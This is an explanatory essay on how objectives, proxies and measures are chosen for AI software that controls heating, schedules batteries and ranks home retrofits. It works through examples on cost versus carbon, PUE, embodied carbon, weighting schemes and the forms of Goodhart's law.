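# Choosing and measuring objectives when AI optimises energy use and other public goods

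## Background: how AI tools act on buildings, and what they are told to achieve

Artificial intelligence (AI) software adjusts heating and cooling in existing buildings through the day, schedules battery charging, and estimates which houses would gain most from a retrofit (work, such as insulation or a new heating system, that cuts a building's energy use or emissions). Each of these uses depends on a number that the software is set to raise or lower, such as kilowatt-hours, an electricity bill or a predicted rating. The number stands in for something people want but cannot easily calculate, usually lower emissions from buildings that stay warm and healthy. How well it does so depends on choices people make before the software runs and on what they measure afterwards.

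### One building, from goal to evaluation

Suppose a housing association owns a block of forty flats with a communal heat pump, which draws heat from the outdoor air and passes it to the radiators. The city wants to cut the block's emissions while keeping the tenants warm and healthy. This is the public goal, meaning the result people want for society.

A public goal can't be measured directly, so the city and the association agree on an outcome measure, the quantity they will use to judge whether they met the goal. Here it might be the tonnes of carbon dioxide that the block's electricity use causes in a year, together with a minimum indoor temperature of 19°C. This measure would miss some problems, because a flat can stay at 19°C and still be damp, or stay that warm because the tenant has blocked the vents.

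The control software needs a figure every half hour, so a yearly total comes too late to guide it. The installer therefore picks a proxy, a quantity used in place of the outcome because it is easier to measure, predict or sell. Electricity cost is the obvious choice, since the supplier publishes the tariff in advance and the association pays the bill. But cost tracks emissions only to the extent that electricity is cleaner in the hours when it is cheaper.

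Next the installer writes the proxy into an objective function, the formula whose value the software tries to make as low (or, in other cases, as high) as possible. A simple version for the block would be:

J = Σ (pₜ × Eₜ) + w × Σ max(0, 19 − Tₜ)

In half-hour t, pₜ is the price of electricity, Eₜ is the amount the heat pump uses and Tₜ is the indoor temperature. The weight w converts a shortfall of one degree for half an hour into money. If the installer sets w at 50p, minimising J means letting the temperature fall a degree below the limit whenever that saves more than 50p in the half hour. How T is measured matters just as much. If it is the average over all forty flats, thirty-nine flats at 20°C and one at 15°C give 19.9°C, and the formula adds no penalty for the cold flat.

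The software then acts, for example by lowering the temperature of the water in the radiators at four in the morning and raising it again at six. The effect depends on the building and the people in it. A valve may stick, or the tenant in the cold flat may plug in a fan heater, which adds to a private electricity bill that J does not include.

The last step is evaluation. At the end of the winter, someone compares the association's bill with the previous year's and announces a saving. If the winter was mild, part of that saving is due to the weather, so a sound evaluation needs a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of how much energy the block would have used without the software. The bill is also only a proxy, so an evaluator who compares only bills doesn't find out what happened to carbon dioxide emissions or damp.

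All of these losses can occur without AI, but an optimiser makes them worse because it searches for low values of J wherever they lie, including where J no longer reflects the goal. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once someone makes it a target.

### Energy, power, cost and carbon

Much confusion about objectives comes from treating energy, power, cost and carbon as the same quantity. Energy is the amount used, which electricity meters record in kilowatt-hours (kWh). Power is the rate at which a building draws energy, in kilowatts (kW), so a 3 kW heater that runs for two hours uses 6 kWh. Cost is energy multiplied by its price, plus any fixed or peak charges in the tariff. Carbon means the carbon dioxide that the energy use causes. Analysts estimate it by multiplying energy by an emissions factor in grams per kWh, which for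 grid electricity changes with the power stations running at the time.

With invented but plausible prices and emissions factors, two ways of heating the same tank of water compare like this:

| | Early evening | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 3 kW for two hours | 6 kW for one hour |
| Energy | 6 kWh | 6 kWh |
| Cost | £1.80 (30p per kWh) | £0.90 (15p per kWh) |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.9 kg (150 g per kWh) | 1.5 kg (250 g per kWh) |

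A controller that minimises cost moves the heating to the night, which halves the bill but raises emissions by two thirds. One that minimises energy scores both schedules equally. The company that runs the local cables may care only that the night schedule doubles the power drawn.

Changing fuel can also reduce energy use without reducing its cost. The United Nations Environment Programme's regular review of the sector, *Global Status Report for Buildings and Construction 2025–2026* (2026), says that heat pumps produce three to five times as much heat as the electricity they consume. A house that needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year would burn about 13,300 kWh of gas in a boiler of 90% efficiency, or use 4,000 kWh of electricity in a heat pump at the bottom of that range. Metered energy use would fall by 70%, but the energy cost would fall only if electricity cost less than about 3.3 times as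 much as gas per kWh.

The same distinctions apply to the world's buildings as a whole. According to UNEP, buildings and construction accounted for 28% of global energy use in 2024. Operating the buildings caused 9.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 26% of energy-related emissions. Including construction raises the share to around 37%, a figure UNEP carries over from its 2023 work. Between 2015 and 2024, floor area grew by 20%, energy demand by about 11% and operational emissions by only 6.5%, partly because electricity became cleaner. A building that used the same amount of energy each year may well have caused less carbon dioxide at the end of that period than at the start.

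These shares need some caution. The previous edition, UNEP's *Global Status Report for Buildings and Construction 2024-2025*, gave 32% of energy and 34% of carbon dioxide. Buildings do not change that fast, so the compilers more likely counted different things and divided by a different total. The current edition equates the 2.1 billion tonnes from cement, steel and aluminium in buildings with 9% of global emissions, but its own operational figures imply a world total near 38 billion tonnes, which would make the share less than 6%.

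### Predictive models, optimisers and learning agents

"AI" in a building usually means one of three kinds of program, or a combination of them. A predictive model estimates an unknown quantity from known ones, such as tomorrow morning's heat demand from a weather forecast and last week's readings. *Artificial Intelligence and Decarbonisation*, a commentary by McArthur, a building researcher at Toronto Metropolitan University, distinguishes "white-box" models, which engineers build from physics, from "black-box" models, which learn patterns from data alone, and "grey-box" hybrids. McArthur warns that black-box models only fit the data they have. Conventional controls keep a building within a narrow band of conditions, so its records contain little about conditions outside that band. This is a problem when planning a new controller, which is worth buying only if it does something the old one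 did not.

An optimiser searches the possible actions for the one that gives the best value of the objective function. For heating, it also needs a predictive model to estimate what each action would do. Engineers call this combination model predictive control. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the controller plans its actions over a forecast period, carries out the first, takes new measurements and forecasts, and plans again. In the block of flats, it might plan a whole day at five in the morning, follow that plan for half an hour, and replace it at half past five.

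A reinforcement-learning agent does not need an explicit model of the building. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that links conditions to actions, to increase the total reward over time. Its reward function is the objective function, evaluated at each step. The agent can learn in the real building or in a simulation. Learning in a real building is slow because each season comes only once a year, and tenants dislike being experimented on.

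People specify an optimiser's objective as a formula and a learning agent's as a reward. A predictive model on its own has no formula for the public goal, only a quantity that someone chose for it to predict, so that choice is easy to overlook.

### Three jobs in existing buildings

AI tools that control building equipment use temperature readings, signs of occupancy, weather forecasts and sometimes prices to choose settings such as the thermostat target, the fan speed and the temperature of the water in the pipes. Most buildings instead use fixed rules that a technician tunes by hand. *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings* (Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as cheap and simple but possibly suboptimal and poor at adapting to change. The owner or operator usually pays to replace them with AI and expects to recover the money through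 lower energy bills, so the AI's objective tends to be reducing the bill.

There is evidence that predictive control and reinforcement learning can cut heating and cooling costs in real buildings, though less than the volume of research suggests. Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 4% of 2,892 relevant papers on these methods concerned field demonstrations. They reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings and judged that 71% of the demonstrations used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. In the rest, the average cost saving, weighted by the length of the test, was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. These cost savings do not translate directly into carbon savings. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported the cost or discussed the difficulty of installing, running and maintaining the systems, so it is hard to say how often the savings exceed the buyer's costs.

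**Scheduling flexible demand and batteries.** Some uses of electricity can be delayed. For example, a water tank can heat at three in the morning, and an electric car only needs to be ready by breakfast. The scheduler uses the tariff, forecasts of demand and any solar output, the battery's state of charge and the occupants' deadlines to produce a timetable. The household or firm that owns the equipment usually pays, sometimes with help from an energy supplier or network operator that wants to move demand away from its peak. The reward comes from a time-of-use tariff, whose price changes with the hour, or from a demand charge, a fee based on the customer's highest power draw in the billing period. A scheduler can earn this reward without saving any energy, and with a battery it will use slightly more, because a battery gives back less energy than it takes in.

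Who sets the objective is an open question. One of the unanswered questions listed in *AI and Data for Decarbonising the Built Environment* (University of Cambridge, 2023) is when occupiers can leave a decision to their energy supplier. The report records a workshop with about forty participants from universities, industry and the public sector.

Some AI tools predict which retrofit suits which building. They use descriptions of buildings, such as age, floor area, wall type and heating system, often with an energy performance certificate (an official rating that assessors usually calculate from a standard model) and, where the owner can get them, meter readings. The tools estimate what each measure would save in each building, or produce a ranked list for a council or landlord to work through. Landlords, housing associations and householders pay for the works, often with public money. UNEP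 reports that Switzerland, for instance, uses a tax of 120 francs per tonne of carbon on certain fossil fuels to help fund its grants.

Mistakes last longer here than in the other two jobs. An operator can correct a bad thermostat setting within the hour, but badly chosen wall insulation may stay for decades, and the owner may never compare the forecast with meter readings. The Cambridge participants found that the necessary data was scattered among organisations reluctant to share it, and they still considered "What do we need to measure?" an open question.

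AI is likely to save only a modest share of the energy buildings use. An article by International Energy Agency (IEA) writers in the energy publication RiEnergia estimates that existing AI uses in buildings could save around 300 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) of electricity a year worldwide if owners adopted them at scale. UNEP's figures for floor area and energy use per square metre imply that buildings use about 35,000 TWh a year in all fuels, so the saving would be a little under 1%. The article lists fragmented ownership, limited digitalisation and inadequate incentives as possible obstacles, and the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* also treats the pace of digitalisation as the limit in buildings. Incentives are often weak in rented property because the landlord who would buy the controls is often not the person who pays for the heat.

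### Pender's alignment argument

The numbers used to assess building retrofits were a problem before anyone applied AI to retrofitting. Pender (2021), in *Making good decisions*, argues that the means of assessing retrofits conflict with the result people intend. She calls this an alignment problem in the sense used by Brian Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* deals with machine learning and human values. She criticises the calculation models that governments and surveyors use to predict energy savings. She also notes that the word "alignment" came from business, where managers devised incentives and indices that staff then learned to game.

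She draws on Christian for five reasons why models go wrong. They start from assumptions that may not suit the case. These assumptions are often hidden, so users cannot trace a bad result to its cause. The risk grows with the complexity of the system, and buildings with people in them are very complex. Models need numbers, but the things that are easy to measure are rarely the things people want to know. Errors also compound, and few models track them.

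Pender's main example is the UK's Standard Assessment Procedure, the calculation behind domestic energy certificates. She says it descends from a model meant to give a rough estimate for a large estate of identical 1980s houses, and that the government adopted this model in 2006 for individual buildings of every type and period. Another example is comfort, which models treat largely as a matter of air temperature. Air temperature is easy to measure, but the body also loses much of its heat by radiation to cold surfaces. Pender also insists that energy, carbon and cost are separate. A model that counts only energy in use can recommend short-lived products, whose repeated manufacture and replacement add carbon over the decades.

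Pender is a physicist and building conservation specialist whose field is moisture in building fabric. She has edited technical volumes for Historic England, the public body for England's heritage. She criticises "fabric first", the policy of insulating and sealing a building before doing anything else, and would start by asking how the occupants use energy and why. Some of her conclusions go well beyond her evidence, such as a 2050 with no air conditioning and perhaps no space heating. Her illustrative figures for windows include no operating energy for either an old sash window or a double-glazed unit, so they leave out the heat that escapes through the glass, and reducing that loss is the main reason for fitting double glazing. UNEP takes nearly the opposite position on policy and calls for deep retrofits on a large scale. It reports that energy demand from Europe's buildings fell by 18%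 between 2010 and 2024, mainly because of stronger efficiency standards and slower growth in floor area.

Her criticism of the assessment does not depend on her view of insulation, however, and it also applies to software that learns from the same assessments. Pender quotes Christian on tools that are said to predict whether someone will reoffend. Their makers have data on arrests and convictions, not on crime, so the tools predict arrests. By the same reasoning, a retrofit model that learns from calculated energy ratings predicts ratings, and its accuracy in doing so does not show how well it predicts metered energy use.

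## Choosing the outcome, the boundary and the unit

Replacing calculated ratings with meter readings would answer part of Pender's criticism. To turn those readings into an outcome measure, someone must still choose which energy uses to count, whether to express them as energy, carbon or money, what to divide the total by and how many years to cover. In *Residential retrofit in the climate emergency*, Fawcett and Topouzi (2020) compare home retrofit standards by these four choices, which they call scope, headline measure, normalisation factor and timescale.

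### Four choices behind one number

Scope means the stages of a building's life and the uses of energy that a figure covers. The standards that Fawcett and Topouzi compared cover the energy people use while they occupy the building. They leave out the energy used to make and install the materials and to demolish the building. Some figures are narrower and cover only heating, cooling and fixed lighting, because appliances belong to the occupant. Excluding appliances is reasonable up to a point, since a landlord can't choose a tenant's television, but it also excludes the fan heater in the cold flat.

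The headline measure may be energy, carbon, cost or a mixture. Delivered energy is what the meter records, while primary energy also includes the losses in producing and transporting it, such as the heat that power stations waste. The London Energy Transformation Initiative, a network of more than 1,000 building professionals, objected to carbon and primary energy as the tests for new homes in England and Wales because a developer could pass them thanks to a cleaner grid, without building better walls. The weakness of delivered energy is that it counts a kilowatt-hour of gas the same as one of wind power. Fawcett and Topouzi conclude that carbon alone is not enough while the carbon content of electricity is changing quickly, and that energy should remain a measure too.

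To compare different buildings, an analyst divides each total by a normalisation factor, such as floor area, number of occupants or degree-days (a measure of how cold the weather was). The result no longer shows the total. The timescale is usually one year of use. An annual figure does not show a peak at six on a January evening, and it suits a retrofit completed in one go better than one that a household spreads over ten years.

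Fawcett and Topouzi argue that a metric can be objective, meaning that it rests on things anyone can observe, without being neutral. They therefore disagree with researchers who list "unbiased" among the qualities of a good metric. Their main example is the energy rating on UK certificates, an index of running cost per square metre. They attribute the use of cost to the importance of fuel poverty (being unable to afford to heat one's home) in British policy. Ireland, working from the same European directive, chose primary energy. Fawcett and Topouzi also cite a study of 29 university residences in which a building's rank could change substantially depending on the energy metric. Their paper, which they call exploratory, is a literature review with two case studies. It does not show how often a different metric would have changed a real decision, but simple arithmetic shows that it easily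 could.

### Insulation or a heat pump

In an illustrative example, a house burns 12,000 kWh of gas a year in a boiler that is 90% efficient, so 10,800 kWh reaches the rooms as heat. Insulation would cut gas use to 9,000 kWh. A heat pump with a seasonal efficiency of 3, meaning it delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity over the year, would need 3,600 kWh of electricity. Gas costs 6p per kWh and emits 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide, while electricity costs 26p per kWh and causes emissions of 0.15 kg. The example leaves out standing charges and installation costs, and uses one emissions factor for electricity all year.

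| | Heat needed (kWh) | Energy bought (kWh) | Annual bill | Carbon dioxide (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 10,800 | 12,000 gas | £720 | 2,160 |
| Insulation | 8,100 | 9,000 gas | £540 | 1,620 |
| Heat pump | 10,800 | 3,600 electricity | £936 | 540 |
| Both | 8,100 | 2,700 electricity | £702 | 405 |

If the owner can afford only one measure, software that minimises the bill or the heat the house needs will recommend insulation, and software that minimises carbon or delivered energy will recommend the heat pump. If the software minimises primary energy, its recommendation depends on the grid. It will recommend insulation if supplying a unit of electricity takes more than 2.5 times as much primary energy as supplying a unit of gas. Each recommendation is correct for its objective, and each could be described as the most efficient option.

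Whether a heat pump raises the bill depends on the equipment as well as fuel prices. In this house, the increase would disappear if the heat pump's seasonal efficiency reached 3.9 or if the old boiler were less than about 69% efficient. ClimateXChange's *Balancing investment in clean heat and energy efficiency in Scottish housing retrofit* (2026), a review of evidence for Scottish policy, cites an estimate that about a third of households in England would pay less after changing from a gas boiler to a heat pump with no other work. Many of the rest would pay around £32 more a year, but 22% of those leaving mains gas would pay over £100 more. The example house, where the bill rises by £216, is in this last group.

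Installing both a heat pump and insulation avoids much of the conflict, provided someone can pay for them. In home energy modelling published by Bath & North East Somerset Council (2025), heat pumps gave by far the largest carbon savings, and the council advised that combining one with insulation was often best where possible. In the table, the combination has the lowest emissions and still costs £18 a year less to run than the original boiler.

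### Ratios that improve while the total gets worse

Suppose three people in a flat of 60 square metres use 9,000 kWh a year, and two people in a detached house of 200 square metres use 20,000 kWh. The house looks better by floor area, because it uses 100 kWh per square metre and the flat uses 150. But per person, the house uses 10,000 kWh and the flat only 3,000. If the owners of the house add a heated room of 40 square metres that needs another 2,000 kWh, the house's energy use per square metre falls to about 92 kWh although its total use rises. The same happened worldwide from 2015 to 2024, when total demand rose but UNEP's figures imply that energy use per square metre fell by about 7%.

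Dividing by the number of people can also mislead, because it makes an overcrowded home look efficient. If one of the three occupants leaves the flat and the heating stays on as before, energy per person rises by half, although the building hasn't changed. Floor area is the more useful divisor for a surveyor who wants to know which walls lose most heat, and occupancy is more useful for a planner who wants to know how much energy it takes to house people. Fawcett and Topouzi say normalisation doesn't help with national climate commitments, because those require an absolute reduction.

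The data centre industry, which runs buildings that house many computer servers, adopted a ratio as its main score. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A score of 1 would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses used no energy. According to IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness*, the measure dates from 2006 and was promoted by an industry consortium, The Green Grid.

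Suppose a centre uses 120 units of energy, of which 100 go to computing, so its PUE is 1.20. More efficient code then cuts computing to 80 units. Cooling and other overheads fall only from 20 to 18, because some of them are fixed. The centre now uses 98 units, 18% less than before, but its PUE has worsened to 98/80, or 1.225. The trade magazine Engineered Systems pointed out this effect, and also asked what happens when manufacturers take the fans out of servers and the building has to move the air instead. The reverse change is an easy way to improve a score. If 5 of the original 120 units move from the building's fans to the servers' fans, the PUE falls from 1.20 to 120/105, or about 1.14, but the total stays the same.

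People in the industry predicted some of this. Uptime Institute's *PUE* (2020) describes an early meeting at which experts warned against using the ratio to compare sites or as a gold standard, and says that people went on to use it in almost exactly those ways. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) In Data Centers?* adds that a centre can score 1.1 while running old, power-hungry servers. PUE remains useful for checking one building's cooling and power supply over time, as long as the computing inside stays much the same.

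PUE was also the measure behind one of the best-known claims for AI in buildings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described how Google and its AI company DeepMind had trained neural networks on sensor records to predict a data centre's future PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended settings within operating limits. The announcement reported a 40% reduction in energy for cooling, which equalled a 15% reduction in "overall PUE overhead", the part of the ratio above 1.

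Neither figure is a cut in total energy use, but eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016), published the same day, reported that overall energy usage had fallen by 15%. If both percentages are right, the cooling in question made up three eighths of the overhead. In a centre that uses 100 units of energy for computing and 20 for overhead, that cooling would take 7.5 units, and a 40% cut would save 3 of the 120 units, or 2.5% of the total. This may still be a large amount of electricity at Google's scale, but the published evidence was a graph of one typical test day with the recommendations switched on and off.

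Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported average savings of around 30% from a successor that controlled the cooling directly. This was a reduction in electricity used per unit of cooling, relative to the site's past performance, so it can't be compared with the earlier 40% to show progress or decline. It also doesn't measure how much cooling the servers needed. More broadly, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), researchers rarely connect a predictive model's accuracy with the energy saved by using it.

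*Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) puts Google's overhead at 0.09 units per unit of computing, against an average of 0.54 in an industry survey. Yet the company's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025. Removing all of this overhead would cut its data centres' electricity use by only about 8%, so improving PUE further can do little to reduce the total.

### Carbon in the materials

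Google's results for the same year also show how much the boundary matters. Brandt reports that operational emissions fell by 2%, after credit for clean energy purchases, while supply-chain emissions grew by 25%. Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, reports a 16% rise in Google's carbon emissions. The 2% fall and the 16% rise can both be correct if the 16% figure includes the supply chain, which covers emissions from making servers and other equipment.

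In housing, the equivalent is embodied carbon, the emissions from making, transporting, installing and disposing of materials and equipment. Adding it to operational carbon gives whole-life carbon. Fawcett and Topouzi cite research in which the embodied share rose from about 20% of a building's emissions to about 50% in advanced new buildings, and above 90% in extreme cases. The share rose mainly because operational emissions fell, so a building with a high embodied share may still have lower total emissions than its neighbours.

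The usual test for a retrofit is carbon payback, the time taken for lower operational emissions to cancel the embodied carbon of the work. Policy@Manchester (2025) reports paybacks of up to seven years for measures in government-funded social housing retrofits. Zune (2025), in *Towards Net-Zero Archetypes*, simulated fourteen types of house in South Yorkshire and found that a whole-house retrofit could pay back in three years with average embodied carbon, but could take up to 18 years depending on materials and equipment. For a heat pump alone, the Bath & North East Somerset Council factsheet gives less than one year. All three estimates depend on modelling or calculation, and they differ partly because they cover different packages of work.

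Payback also depends on what else the owner does. Suppose the insulation in the example house has 1,620 kg of embodied carbon. With the gas boiler, it avoids 540 kg a year and pays back in three years. If the house already has a heat pump, the same insulation avoids only 135 kg a year and takes twelve years to pay back, or longer if the grid becomes cleaner. But it saves more money with the heat pump, £234 a year on electricity compared with £180 a year on gas. A tool that scores each measure separately against the existing house will miss both effects.

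Some specialists would leave whole-life carbon out for now. Fawcett and Topouzi cite an argument that standards should favour energy over carbon and set many life-cycle issues aside, so that the industry gets on with constructing low-energy buildings. Embodied carbon figures are uncertain and take time to collect. If a measure saves as much carbon as it embodies within a year or two, omitting embodied carbon will seldom change the decision. The omission could well change the decision for thick wall insulation in a house with a heat pump, or for replacing equipment that still works, and in those cases even a rough estimate is better than counting embodied carbon as zero.

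### Warmth, air and who benefits

A retrofit can succeed but save little energy if the household had been under-heating its home. A family that keeps its rooms at 16°C to save money may insulate the walls, spend the same on heating as before and have rooms at 19°C. The meter shows no saving, but the family is warmer and probably healthier. ClimateXChange lists this among the benefits of insulating under-heated homes. If a council trains a model to find the houses with the largest metered savings, the model will tend to rank such families at the bottom.

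Under the Scottish definition, a household is in fuel poverty if adequate heating would take more than 10% of its income after housing costs and what remains is too little for an acceptable standard of living. In 2024, 28.7% of Scottish households met that definition. For one of these households, the heat pump in the example would succeed on the carbon measure but add £216 a year to a bill the household already couldn't afford. ClimateXChange found little research on how the balance between insulation and clean heat affects fuel poverty, and apparently none that used the method behind the Scottish Government's statistics.

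An energy target can also overlook air quality and damp. Sealing draughts reduces heat loss, but it also reduces the flow of air that carries moisture out of kitchens and bathrooms. Zune warns that insulation without attention to ventilation can lead to damp and mould, and cites the external wall insulation of 386 private homes in Fishwick as a large-scale failure of piecemeal retrofit. An annual energy figure includes the heat saved but not the damp, repairs or illness, so software trained on it would not be penalised for recommending work that repeats such a failure.

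An average also doesn't show who gains. ClimateXChange notes that owner-occupiers may want the lowest cost over the life of the equipment, while renters may care most that their bills do not rise. A landlord who pays for a heat pump can meet a target by reporting the lower emissions, while the tenants pay for the electricity. Adding up savings across a housing estate counts £100 saved by a comfortable household the same as £100 saved by one that goes without heat.

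### Weights, limits and fronts

With several goals in play, the simplest method is a weighted sum. For the example house the score might be the annual bill plus a price for each tonne of carbon dioxide:

Score = bill + λ × tonnes

Here λ (lambda) is the price per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the software looks for the lowest score. If the owner can choose only insulation or a heat pump, insulation has the lower score until λ reaches about £367, above which the heat pump does. A weighted sum is easy to compute and to run unattended, and anyone who can see λ knows how much the designer would pay to avoid a tonne.

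Less obviously, the weighted score can rule out a compromise that some owners might want. Suppose the owner could also buy a hybrid system in which the heat pump supplies half the heat and the gas boiler the rest. The bill would be £828 and the emissions 1,350 kg, so the hybrid would be cheaper to run than the heat pump alone and produce lower emissions than insulation. But no value of λ selects the hybrid, because at every carbon price either insulation or the heat pump has a lower score.

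With hard limits, the software instead minimises one quantity and rejects any option that breaks a limit on another. Told to "minimise carbon, with a bill of no more than £850", it would select the hybrid. Limits suit goods that people should never trade away, such as a safe minimum temperature for an elderly tenant or enough fresh air to prevent mould. Under a weighted sum, a large enough saving can always outweigh the harm of a colder bedroom.

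When an option is close to a limit, a small change can rule it out and make the outcome much worse. Suppose the landlord can now afford both measures and must minimise carbon without raising the annual bill above the original £720. Insulation plus a heat pump costs £702 a year to run, so it qualifies, with emissions of 405 kg. If electricity rises by a penny to 27p, the bill becomes £729 and the combination no longer qualifies. The software then chooses insulation alone, which has four times the emissions, because the combination is £9 a year over the limit.

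Engineers have run into both problems in working buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learning controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, subject to 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. Penalties would have suited the 24, since small violations were acceptable, but the team found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". Some of the limits conflicted, so at times the controller had no permitted action, and others ruled out settings that the old controller had been using. The engineers had to review the limits with the equipment supplier, Trane, and relax several. In three-month trials, the controller then saved about 9% and 13% of energy at the two sites compared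 with Trane's own rules.

The third method postpones the choice by first finding the Pareto front. An option is on the front if no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. If bills and carbon are the only goals, the front for the example house consists of insulation alone and insulation with a heat pump. The heat pump alone is excluded because adding insulation improves both figures. If installation cost is added as a third goal, the heat pump alone and doing nothing also join the front. A housing association can show its tenants this list so they can see what each step towards lower emissions would cost before anyone sets weights.

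With six or seven goals, nearly every option is best at something, so a front does little to narrow the choice. A controller that must act every five minutes also can't wait for people to choose from it. Fronts therefore seem best suited to slow decisions such as retrofits, where there is time to debate the options. For daily control, it is sensible to set hard limits for health and safety and use weights for the other goals, after testing how much the result changes when the weights do.

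### Who sets the weights

In the cooling trials, the building managers and Trane set the limits, and Luo and colleagues treated staying within them as evidence that the occupants were as comfortable as before. This practice is common and mostly harmless in a shopping centre, where a visitor who feels cold can leave. It is harder to defend in a block of flats, where the owner has a fair claim to decide how hard to run the equipment but the residents have to live with the resulting temperatures.

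Occupants have the best claim to set the weight on their own comfort. It is largely up to them whether to live at 18°C or pay more to live at 21°C, and a designer who picks one temperature for forty flats will get it wrong for many of them. Occupants are less well placed to set the weight on carbon. Almost all the benefit of lower emissions goes to other people, so a self-interested household would set that weight near zero. A government should set it instead, because it can at least be held accountable by the people affected. A company that sells the software and takes a share of the bill savings is probably the worst candidate to set the weights, because it earns more when the system puts more weight on cutting bills.

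Legislation rarely sets numerical weights for competing objectives. The Scottish Government has statutory duties to reach net zero emissions and to eradicate fuel poverty, but no exchange rate between them. ClimateXChange recommends against prescribing one retrofit pathway for all homes and in favour of more extensive measures for people in or near fuel poverty. Anyone turning this advice into software still has to specify how much more extensive. If a council decides that each pound on a fuel-poor household's bill should count double, the carbon price at which the heat pump beats insulation rises from about £367 to £733 a tonne. An analyst could make that change in one line of code, and the tenants would not know unless the council published it.

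## Why a good proxy can fail once it is optimised

A proxy can match the goal closely in past records and fail when someone starts to optimise it. If the council published its weights, tenants could see what the software was minimising, but they couldn't tell whether a low score would still mean lower emissions and warm homes once the software had searched hard for one.

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and the anthropologist Marilyn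 Strathern with popularising it. Campbell's law is the related claim that the more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is on people to corrupt it.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the simplest, called regressional, choosing the options that score highest on an imperfect proxy also tends to select options with large upward errors in their scores. A council that renovates the houses with the highest predicted savings will therefore choose many houses whose savings the model has overestimated.

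Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the link between proxy and goal was observed. For example, software might save heat by reducing ventilation, which makes the indoor air more humid. In a room at 20°C, water condenses on a wall corner at 14°C only when relative humidity reaches about 68%. If past humidity always stayed between 45% and 60%, then in the records less ventilation saves energy and never causes condensation. Software relying on those records could reduce ventilation until humidity reaches 70%, and water would condense on the corner.

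In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but acting on the proxy does not improve the goal. On a housing estate, low heating bills may go with warm rooms because good insulation causes both. A controller that lowers the bills by supplying less heat does not change the insulation, so the rooms get colder. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind.

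Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Suppose a network operator pays a building's owner for every kilowatt by which demand falls below the previous week's level. An owner who normally uses 100 kW can use 120 kW for a week, then go back to 100 kW and be paid for a 20 kW reduction. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

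Knowing which mechanism is at work helps, because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Statistics can correct regressional errors and an experiment can expose a causal mistake, but neither will stop an owner from gaming the payments after working out how the operator calculates them.

### Why the best predictions disappoint

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that retrofits would cut energy use by an average of 10% across a large stock of homes, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between homes. A model predicts each home's saving with an error that averages zero, has a standard deviation of 4 points and is unrelated to the true saving. Both the savings and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

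The predictions vary more than the savings do, because they contain the errors as well as the real differences between homes. Their variance is 3² + 4² = 25, of which only 9 comes from real differences. A home with a predicted saving of 20% is 10 points above the average, and on average 9/25 of that lead is real:

Expected saving = 10 + (9/25) × 10 = 13.6%

The true saving of such a home averages 13.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, so the chance that it reaches 20% is less than one in 250.

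This happens even though the model is unbiased, meaning that its overestimates and underestimates cancel out among homes with the same true saving. The council has to select homes by predicted saving because it does not know the true savings. A prediction of 20% could come from a home that would save 14% and was overestimated by 6 percentage points, or from one that would save 26% and was underestimated by 6. Homes that would save 14% are common but very few would save 26%, so most predictions of 20% are overestimates.

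The gap widens as the council becomes choosier:

| Homes selected | Average prediction | Average true saving | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Top half | 14.0% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Top 10% | 18.8% | 13.2% | 5.6 |
| Top 1% | 23.3% | 14.8% | 8.5 |

Selection still helps here, since the true saving rises with every step down the table, but the council's budget will fall short if it has counted on 23.3%. The model's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with true savings across all homes but only about 0.23 within the top 1%, so the order of homes on a short list is mostly chance.

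Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern "benign" Goodhart, meaning that the correlation between the proxy and the goal fades among the selected cases while the goal keeps improving. Their proof assumes that the goal varies more than the error. In these homes the error varies more than the goal, but the standard formula for normal distributions gives the same pattern.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, using Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with what people knew beforehand. The calculation above does this, and a council could print 13.6% instead of 20%. The correction can change the ranking only if the typical error differs between homes. For example, a home with a predicted saving of 18% and a typical error of only 2 points has an expected saving of 10 + (9/13) × 8, or about 15.5%, so it should rank above the home with the prediction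 of 20%.

To make this correction, the council needs meter readings from homes it has already renovated, so that it can work out how large the errors are. A real model may also be biased, which would add to the shortfall or offset it.

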